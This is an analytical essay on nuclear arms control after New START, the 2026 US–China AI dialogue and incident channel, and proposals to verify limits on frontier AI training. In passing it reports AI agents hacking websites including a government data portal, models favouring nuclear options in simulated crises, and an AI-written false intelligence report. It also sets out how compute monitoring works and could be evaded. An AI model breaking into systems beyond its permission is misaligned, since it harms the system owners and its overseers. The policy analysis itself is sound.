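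The day after the treaty ended, a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva that a new agreement would have to take account of China's build-up and all of Russia's nuclear weapons. These include short-range weapons and unusual new ones that New START did not cover. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reads his statement more as a refusal to accept unequal constraints than as a rejection of arms control. The Russian government said both sides wanted talks soon, but that it could hardly imagine extending the limits informally.

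American officials met Russian and then Chinese officials in Geneva later that month. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Russia would stay within the old limits if the United States met certain conditions. China's ambassador had so far ruled out joining the negotiations.

### Has the balance held?

In the sense that mattered most to Waltz, the balance has held. Neither Russia nor the United States can attack the other without risking a devastating reply, with or without New START. Their forces were also close to equal when the treaty ended. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute gave these estimates for January 2025:

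| | Deployed warheads | Warheads in military stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 1,718 | 4,309 |
| China | 24 | 600 |

The deployed totals exceed 1,550 partly because the institute counts the weapons at bomber bases, while the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. China keeps most of its warheads separate from its missiles.

The United States has about 1,900 undeployed warheads and Russia has about 2,600, though many of Russia's are for short-range weapons. Both countries could change the balance quickly by loading some of these warheads onto existing missiles. Congress prepared for this in July 2025, when it provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the United States had closed to meet New START's limits. The law barred the Pentagon from committing the money before March 2026.

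New START's inspectors could check at close range how many warheads a missile carried, which satellites cannot do. Without inspectors, neither side can rule out that the other is adding warheads, and each may add some of its own to be safe. Chatham House (2026) warns that this uncertainty makes unintended escalation in a crisis more likely. It also says the cost of an arms race may make governments more interested in treaties again.

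The loss of information may therefore matter more than the loss of the limits themselves. Michael Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, argues that a new treaty with Russia should focus on inspections and information rather than numerical limits. Waltz could accept less emphasis on limits, but if ratios do not matter, knowing the exact numbers should not matter much either. Albertson's proposal makes more sense on Glaser's view, in which better information about a rival can prevent an unnecessary build-up.

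China's arsenal has grown most. The Los Angeles Times puts it at about 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by early 2026. New START was in force throughout that period but did not apply to China, so its expiry cannot have caused the growth. The United States had also planned to replace its missiles, submarines and bombers while the treaty was in force. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* puts the cost of that programme at $1.7 trillion over thirty years. It is too early to tell how much larger the American and Russian forces will become, because the limits ended less than a year ago and new submarines and missiles take many years to build.

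### Three large arsenals

China's growth has made the United States less willing to accept equality with Russia alone. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that an agreement that ignored China's build-up would leave the United States and its allies less safe. Perkovich explains that Washington wants to be able to deter Russia and China at the same time and, if deterrence fails, to defeat both. In the American view, each of them needs only to deter the United States and its allies.

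The demands conflict. If the United States insists on having as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on having as many as the United States, both demands can be met only if China has none. If China had 600, the United States would want 600 more than Russia, and Russia would then build 600 more to catch up, which would put the United States 600 short again.

A government that cared only about retaliation could escape this problem. Suppose the United States has 1,550 warheads and needs 200 left after an attack to retaliate. If Russia alone could destroy 70 per cent of them, 465 would survive, and if Russia and China together could destroy 80 per cent, 310 would survive, which is still enough. The United States would need to respond only if China's new weapons greatly increased the share of US warheads that an attack could destroy.

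But American plans also include striking enemy nuclear forces, which makes the size of China's arsenal matter more. In 2021 satellite images showed that China was building about 320 missile silos in three fields. If American planners assigned two warheads to each silo, they would need 640, or about 41 per cent of New START's limit. If they chose not to target the silos, they would have to give up an aim that has shaped American forces for decades. China has reason to fear that aim, and Perkovich thinks it is expanding its arsenal partly to make sure that enough missiles would survive an American attack.

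More than two powers have agreed to limit arms before. Five signed the Washington naval treaty, and the London treaty of 1930 let its members build more if an outsider threatened them. But Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922, whereas China has shown no wish to make its inferiority permanent and has long said that the United States and Russia should make deep cuts first. Russia wants any new agreement to take British and French weapons into account, as the Soviet Union did before Gorbachev dropped the demand. Snidal argued that adding states eases the worry about relative gains, but his argument needs many states of similar size. With only three, each has to worry that the other two will combine.

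China's growing arsenal explains only part of what went wrong. Inspections stopped because of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and Putin suspended New START during the worst period in relations since the Cold War. That sequence supports Gray's view that arms control fails when hostility makes it most necessary. China's buildup better explains why Washington did not take up Putin's offer to keep the treaty's limits for another year. Accepting would not have put the United States at a lasting disadvantage against China, since a year is a short time in which to build nuclear forces, but it would have left the United States less free to prepare a larger force of its own.

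Contacts among the nuclear powers increased later in 2026. Officials from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France met in New York in October but did not publish what they discussed. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) also describes quiet talks between Washington and Beijing. The United States accuses China of carrying out a small nuclear test in June 2020, equal to about ten tons of TNT. CNN reported that the Americans had considered mutual visits to test sites and that China had suggested visits to weapons laboratories. Chinese officials denied making that offer.

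On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set no limits and no steps towards any, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Earlier that day Trump had said that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons before China would stop building more. He added that a country needs only "about ten", but that deep cuts would be hard for him. Waltz would have agreed that so few are enough, but the difficulty Trump described illustrates how little such reasoning has influenced the size of arsenals. Xi neither repeated nor withdrew China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut first.

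The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* considers what the United States, Russia and China could agree on. Its most ambitious idea is a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. China would probably stay below that even if it put a missile in every launcher it has, so it could accept equal terms without stopping its current build-up. The limit would still rule out a much larger build-up later, but the Council warns that the arrangement could become unstable without verification.

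Advance notice of missile launches would be easier to agree on. Russia already has such arrangements with the United States and China. China has rejected calls for a new agreement, but it voluntarily warned the United States and other countries before test-firing long-range missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

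## The AI agreements between the United States and China

Trump and Xi discussed artificial intelligence in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September, and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their governments have no treaty on AI, but they have a 2024 statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. None of these limits what either country can build, and none provides for verification or enforcement.

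### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Officials from the two governments held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends avoiding this mismatch in later talks. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently, according to a White House statement translated in Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, a Slovak news report. No further formal talks on AI took place for about two years.

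On 19 May 2026, shortly after Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at the time. When Fox News asked Trump whether the two countries had agreed on any guardrails, he said they had talked about it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

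The first round took place in the United States in September, as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. War on the Rocks (2026) reports that the Americans proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

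Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own list of results. According to the Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical but uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, instead of "AI". The Chinese account of the leaders' conversation adds that AI must stay under human control. The two militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

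Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen nine days later, Xi repeated that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent was more specific on American television the next day, saying both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

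Bessent and He's teams were due to hold another round of talks before the end of November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or whether the two sides shared any information there about how they test their models.

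### What the governments promised

| | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | How far AI may shape that decision through warnings and advice |
| Beijing, May 2026 | The governments will hold talks on AI | The agenda, the dates and who takes part |
| Washington, September 2026 | The next talks will be in November, and the two countries will set up a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, who answers, and whether either side has to report one |
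| Shenzhen, November 2026 | By Bessent's account, no major military operation should begin without a human involved | What "major" and "involved" mean, and whether China accepts his wording |

The most concrete promise is the incident channel, but the governments have not published how it will work. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in by an AI system or a market crash. A government that wanted to keep an accident quiet could decide that it was not an incident.

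The promises about human control have a different gap, because a president can make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons and still rely on a false warning from an AI system. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. A leader who followed such advice would still be keeping to the 2024 statement. The Shenzhen understanding has the same weakness, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after a few seconds is "involved". According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

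### Why a warning is easier than a limit

War on the Rocks classes the September measures as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and make each more transparent to the other, so that neither starts a war by mistake. Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control was broad enough to include both, but the distinction is useful here because the two affect relative power very differently.

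Grieco's formula helps explain why. Suppose the United States and China would each gain 3 from an incident channel, and that each has a sensitivity to relative gains, k, of 2. There is no gap, so the channel is worth 3 to both. If China gained 4 instead, the channel would still be worth 3 − 2(4 − 3), or 1, to the United States. Suppose that a limit on AI capability would make both countries safer but would end the United States' lead, so that it gained 2 and China gained 5. The limit would be worth 2 − 2(5 − 2), or −4, to the United States, which would refuse it even though it would be safer with the limit.

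Both countries have reason to want warnings. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, which carry out tasks online with little supervision, hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, pointed out that if agents hacked into sensitive American or Chinese systems the same way, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not attacking. War on the Rocks reports that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between the two countries in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

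A phone call may not settle such a case, because an attacker would also say it was an accident. Suppose Chinese officials find an American agent in the computers that run a power grid, and think an accident and an attack equally likely. If the Americans would call to explain 80 per cent of the time after an accident and 60 per cent of the time during an attack, a call raises the chance of an accident only from 50 to 57 per cent. If they would both call and hand over the means to shut the agent down 80 per cent of the time after an accident and 10 per cent of the time during an attack, doing both raises the chance to 89 per cent.

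The channel will therefore work best if governments use it to share information that an attacker would withhold. This is hard because explaining how an agent escaped and how to stop it might reveal how an American company builds and controls its systems, and China would have to disclose which of its networks the agent had entered. This transparency–security trade-off is much less severe than it was in Iraq, because each side chooses what to disclose and neither has to admit inspectors.

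Keeping humans in control of military operations could reduce a country's relative power more than giving a warning does. A leader has good reason to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands whatever the other country does, so the two countries gave up little in the 2024 statement. Conventional operations are different if the side that decides faster wins. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and that without clear limits commanders under pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. Each military might then want to remove the human from its own decisions while the other kept one, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither could check by satellite whether a person had approved the other's orders. Of the agreements, the Shenzhen understanding thus comes closest to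 restricting something the two militaries may want, and it is the only one without an agreed text.

### How earlier channels worked

Washington and Moscow used their hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the coast of Sinai. Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leaders that American aircraft heading towards the area were going only to investigate. An AI incident channel would similarly let one side explain something the other can detect and might take for an attack. But the Soviets could check Johnson's explanation by watching where the aircraft went, and it is harder to tell from outside what an AI agent is meant to do.

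The hotline did less to calm the crisis of October 1973. When Leonid Brezhnev suggested that Soviet troops might intervene alone, the United States put its forces around the world on a higher alert. The two governments could talk, but the Americans thought a visible threat would be more convincing. Washington and Moscow set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in 1987 and extended their work to cyber incidents in 2013. On 31 October 2016, according to War on the Rocks, Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. He was complaining about something he believed Russia was doing on purpose, rather than clearing up an accident.

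The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 gave the American and Soviet navies rules as well as a way to talk. For example, ships could not simulate attacks by aiming their weapons at a passing ship, and naval officers met every year to go through complaints. Serious incidents became less common, although the better relations of the early 1970s may have helped too. The rules did not settle where ships could go. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters where the governments disagreed about the right of passage. The next year, the two governments agreed on a common interpretation of that right.

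This suggests that the AI channel would be more useful if it had rules, such as a shared list of systems that agents must stay out of. It would also need regular meetings between people who understand the technology, but economic officials lead the dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the approval of two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, set thresholds and follow up.

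The American and Chinese militaries already hold talks much like those under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to review how each had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Their crisis communication group had met in Washington earlier that month. The leaders wanted the crisis memorandum as soon as possible, but it was still unfinished in early December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to disagreements within the American government.

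China has also cut off such contacts when relations were bad. In August 2022 it cancelled the maritime talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Gray would have expected this, since the governments stopped talking when a misunderstanding was most likely. Rivals do not always behave this way, since Washington and Moscow used their hotline during two Middle Eastern wars. But Moscow treated the hotline as a tool for emergencies, whereas Beijing has withheld contact in protest.

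### Chips and the American lead

A realist can point out that the United States gave up nothing it valued in September. Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" and that it led China in AI by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks this confidence made it easier for Trump to approve the talks, but he considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

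Bessent argues that American companies have to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are using in cyberattacks. In early December, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, made a similar argument about power in general. He said the United States was not trying to strangle China or change its regime, but insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific. Defensive realists would see a difficulty, because the balance cannot favour both countries, and China has to take Colby's word that the United States wants its advantage only for safety.

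The United States kept restricting China's access to chips throughout the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies could rent computing power. The Treasury, which Bessent runs, and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent was therefore in charge of both the AI dialogue and much of the policy meant to slow China down. The best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip.

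China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. According to 聯合新聞網's *美政府示警大陸投資風險*, the ministry complained on 1 December that the new rule was meant to suppress Chinese AI and that the Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups, without evidence, for allegedly stealing trade secrets. Despite the dispute, Xi met Trump and called for more coordination on AI risks.

This is consistent with Waltz's theory. Export controls are a form of self-help that the United States can use without China's agreement, and the two governments can warn each other of accidents while they compete over everything else. Glaser would ask whether the controls make China more dangerous by convincing it that the United States wants dominance. *What is the real variable in China-US ties in the AI era?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, claims that containment has only spurred China on.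 Bessent's remarks give this some support. He said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

### Chinese views of the dialogue

Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, predicted before the September talks that they would yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". Asia Times reports that he thought the United States would not compromise on what China really wants, access to technology and looser export controls, and that he saw Trump's approach as a tactic for the midterm elections. Chen was right about access to chips, but so far he looks less right about the elections. After the Republicans' losses, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University observed that Trump's basic approach to China had not changed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to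 steer China-US relations* (2026).

Other Chinese analysts put more weight on the shared danger. Xiao (2026), who works on security at Tsinghua University, calls continued dialogue a strategic necessity in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* because the risks of advanced models cross borders. Xiao does not expect talks to end the rivalry, but thinks they could keep it from causing a crisis. Tsinghua CISS, at the same university, warns in an analysis that strategic competition may overshadow the dialogue unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims. It also complains that the lack of a clear public agenda has let the United States shape many of the proposed topics. Asked whether the bilateral talks were enough to govern AI, China's foreign ministry said that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental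 dialogue* (2026).

The Global Times commentary suggests starting with specific tasks, such as testing models for safety and fighting cybercrime, because each one the two countries complete would add to their trust. This is close to Schelling's idea of splitting a large bargain into small steps, which works only if each side learns something from the steps. A greedy state would be as willing as a peaceful one to set up a hotline, so by Glaser's reasoning, agreeing to one is almost no evidence of either country's motives. But by using the hotline, each government can learn whether the other answers and whether what it says about an accident turns out to be true.

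Joint work on testing would reveal more, because comparing methods in any detail would require each government to show the other something about what its best models can do and where they fail. In the Caixin article, the next subject worth discussing is what developers must legally do before they release a system, and Bessent included pre-release testing on his own list in November. Yet such work is hard to reconcile with Trump's refusal to open up to China while the United States is ahead. That refusal would allow a discussion of general practices but not an exchange of test results on the most capable models.

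The dialogue also depends on the trade talks it is part of. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce expires in January. If the truce collapses, they will have to decide whether Bessent and He should keep discussing AI while their governments raise tariffs on each other.

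## Proposals for a verified limit on frontier AI

The United States and China have promised each other talks, warnings and human control over weapons, but neither has agreed to build less capable AI than it could. Some researchers propose a treaty in which both countries would limit frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. They fear that companies will soon build superintelligence, AI smarter than people in every way, before anyone knows how to control it, and that no country will slow down while its rival keeps going. Neither government would take the other's word that it was complying, so much of the researchers' work is about how to verify compliance.

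### Two draft agreements

The fullest proposal is Plan A, in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. The plan is written as a story about how a deal might go. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models but keep using their existing ones, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese news report. Most other countries join by 2030. AI then improves slowly until 2035, when it matches top human experts, and governments hold it at that level while researchers learn how to train honest systems and test them. The limits ease from 2040 if that work has succeeded.

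During the pause, each country would declare its compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres, and companies could train models only at audited sites. All AI research would be public. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each country could knock out computing capacity that the other had built under the deal if it collapsed. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the people who proposed the plan put the chance that something like it will happen at 5 to 20 per cent.

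*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) describes a stricter draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a model. The cap has no end date and would last until development could continue without risking catastrophe. People could keep using today's safe applications. In a talk on the draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher considers punishing violators by imposing sanctions or destroying their infrastructure.

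The drafts differ most over research. The AI Futures Project would publish it so that nobody can get ahead in secret. The institute would ban any research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. A ban is harder to verify, because a few people can work on an idea without a data centre, but publication helps countries that are behind catch up. The institute's researchers think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will.

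### Counting chips

Both drafts rely on the enormous amount of computation needed to train a frontier model. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose a training run achieves 40 per cent of that speed and a treaty bans runs above 10²⁶ operations. A thousand chips would need about eight years to reach the limit, and 100,000 chips would need about a month. Inspectors who know how many chips a country has, and where they are, therefore know roughly what it could train.

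The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Most chips already sold sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of them, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a sympathetic blog post on Astral Codex Ten. The two countries would then move the chips to licensed sites that the other's auditors could visit.

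The missing 1.5 per cent could still matter. In a country with the equivalent of 10 million H100s, that share would be 150,000, enough to complete the forbidden run in under three weeks. Smuggling makes the count harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Inspectors will not find those chips through sellers' records. The Chinese government could probably find many of them, but it might not declare all that it found.

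Plan A's supporters reply that a hidden project would be too small to keep up. In the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. This is a good answer while frontier AI is advancing, but it is weaker during a pause, when a cheater has to catch up with a fixed level of capability.

Ordinary computers are a smaller worry. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that used advanced AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, more than any government could organise in secret.

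### Checking what the chips do

The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions during the day and to help train a forbidden model at night. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to confirm both that the declared work was what the owner said it was and that nobody is using a large number of chips for anything undeclared.

One method, compute accounting, resembles a financial audit. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose its owner keeps a log, and auditors can confirm what the chips did for 6.8 million of those hours. The unexplained 400,000 would allow about 6 × 10²³ operations, far below a limit of 10²⁶. But 200 sites with gaps of that size could exceed the limit if they were able to work together on one training run. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify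 International Agreements About AI Development* that governments may have to monitor fairly small data centres, because training spread over many sites is getting easier.

To confirm the log, auditors could rerun a random sample of the recorded work and see whether they get the same results. If a cheat has faked 50 entries and the auditors rerun each entry with a probability of 1 per cent, they have about a 39 per cent chance of picking at least one fake. At 5 per cent, the chance rises to 92 per cent. However, the auditors would need the owner's code, data and model to rerun the work. Both countries would therefore have to trust that the computers used for the reruns would not leak them, and no such shared facility exists.

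Limits on the connections between chips would reveal much less. Chips used to train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips used to answer questions need to send out little more than text. Engineers could join chips in groups of, say, 128 and give each group only a slow connection to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only small changes to existing technology, as long as inspectors could watch the equipment.

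| Method | Could governments use it now? | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site and installing cameras | Yes, if the host lets inspectors in | Where the chips are and how many there are |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Yes, with little preparation | Whatever the staff know, including unrelated secrets |
| Satellites, spies and intercepted messages | Yes, without consent | Whatever the rival's agencies can find |
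| Chips that report their location | No, the chips first need better protection against tampering | Perhaps only a general location |
| Thin links between groups of chips | Soon, with modified equipment | How the owner arranges its chips |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | No, though engineers could add some to existing chips | The work itself, if a device leaks |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns | No, they also need shared, trusted computers | When sites are busy, and the work itself if the computers leak |
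| Security features inside chips | Partly, but strong versions pose unsolved problems | A detailed record of the work, if the protection fails |

A chip can report its location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip proves its identity with a secret key. Protection against tampering matters because anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place.

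Engineers are also working on ways to prove what a computer did without revealing how. In November 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times the normal computation. Proving one reply in a thousand would therefore add about 7 per cent to the total. Anthropic says such proofs could help to check limits on the pace of AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026). They would show that a declared system was running the declared model, but could not rule out a second, hidden one.

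Estimates of when the other tools will be ready vary. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology its plan needs will be ready in one to two years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could check rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues warn that until engineers have made much more progress, a determined state could probably get round the devices inside and beside the chips. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to start preparing verification now.

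A treaty would not have to wait for all this. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a post by a self-described non-expert, points out that a pause today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. A shutdown would be simpler to check, because inspectors would not have to work out what the chips were computing. But both countries would lose the useful work those data centres do, including permitted work. Better verification tools would let them turn the machines back on.

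### What a rival would learn

In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not cover underground tests. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* uses the episode to warn that better technology alone will not settle how much access is enough, because each government has to judge how much doubt it can accept.

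The transparency–security trade-off is severe for AI because the same cluster of chips may serve ordinary customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector who checks its workload may learn how quickly the country could redirect computing power in a crisis, or where its bottlenecks are. Even repeated confirmations only that a site is within the rules can show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Data that looks harmless today may reveal more once a rival has better AI to analyse it.

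Engineers hope to limit what information leaves the inspected site. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed* recommends checking a narrow set of claims while withholding models, training data and customers' data. Amodo is building a pilot system and so has an interest in recommending one. An article in War on the Rocks adds that the inspected country should be able to see for itself what a monitoring device has collected and passed on, but says it is conjecture whether such a system could withstand a determined state. Chinese officials who remember the American antennas in the equipment used to inspect Iraq would want to take apart any American device, and American officials would want to do the same with a Chinese one. Baker and colleagues therefore want devices that both sides have vetted.

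### Gan's clock

Even if inspectors can detect violations, they must do so early enough for the other country to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time available to respond changes during a pause.

In Gan's main example, a leading country is six months ahead of a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has discovered, which at first accounts for 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so it needs about 12 months to catch up instead of six. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time is

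ln(1 + u) / c

where c is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. With c at 0.133 and u at 3.9, this gives 12 months.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore has four times the compute it began with and does research twice as fast. It can catch up in 8.6 months, or in 5.7 months if it waits two years before cheating.

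Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to prevent this. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer in time is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If the rival finds the cheating in time, it resumes development and the cheat gets 1. Let q be the chance of that. A country does at least as well by complying when

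2.5 ≥ 1q + 3.2(1 − q)

or when q is at least about 32 per cent. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can deter cheating even if it would miss most attempts.

If the countries monitor intensively enough to find a continuing violation at an average rate of m per month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance reaches 32 per cent only if mw is at least 0.383. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The agreement therefore needs a response window of at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

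| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from avoiding a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh the agreement's value to each country.

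If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement needs a window of only 3.45 months and lasts to month 31.8. The example ends there because a state that began cheating later could not catch up before the pause is due to end at month 36. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after finding a violation, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

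The countries can also make the agreement last longer by promising to do equal amounts of safety research and checking that they have done it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this reduces the risk of catastrophe under cooperation by about a third. That makes cooperation slightly more valuable and cheating less tempting, so the agreement lasts to month 25.5. Plan A would require countries to comply for about five years.

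Gan stresses that the inputs are illustrative and the dates are not forecasts. There is no evidence of what survival or a lead in AI is worth to a government in these units, and the amount subtracted for monitoring is also an assumption. That amount covers only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets that inspections might reveal to an enemy. If those secrets were worth 0.3 to each country, each would gain only 1.2 from the agreement before subtracting the resources used for monitoring, the necessary window would rise to about 8.6 months, and cooperation would end after roughly a year.

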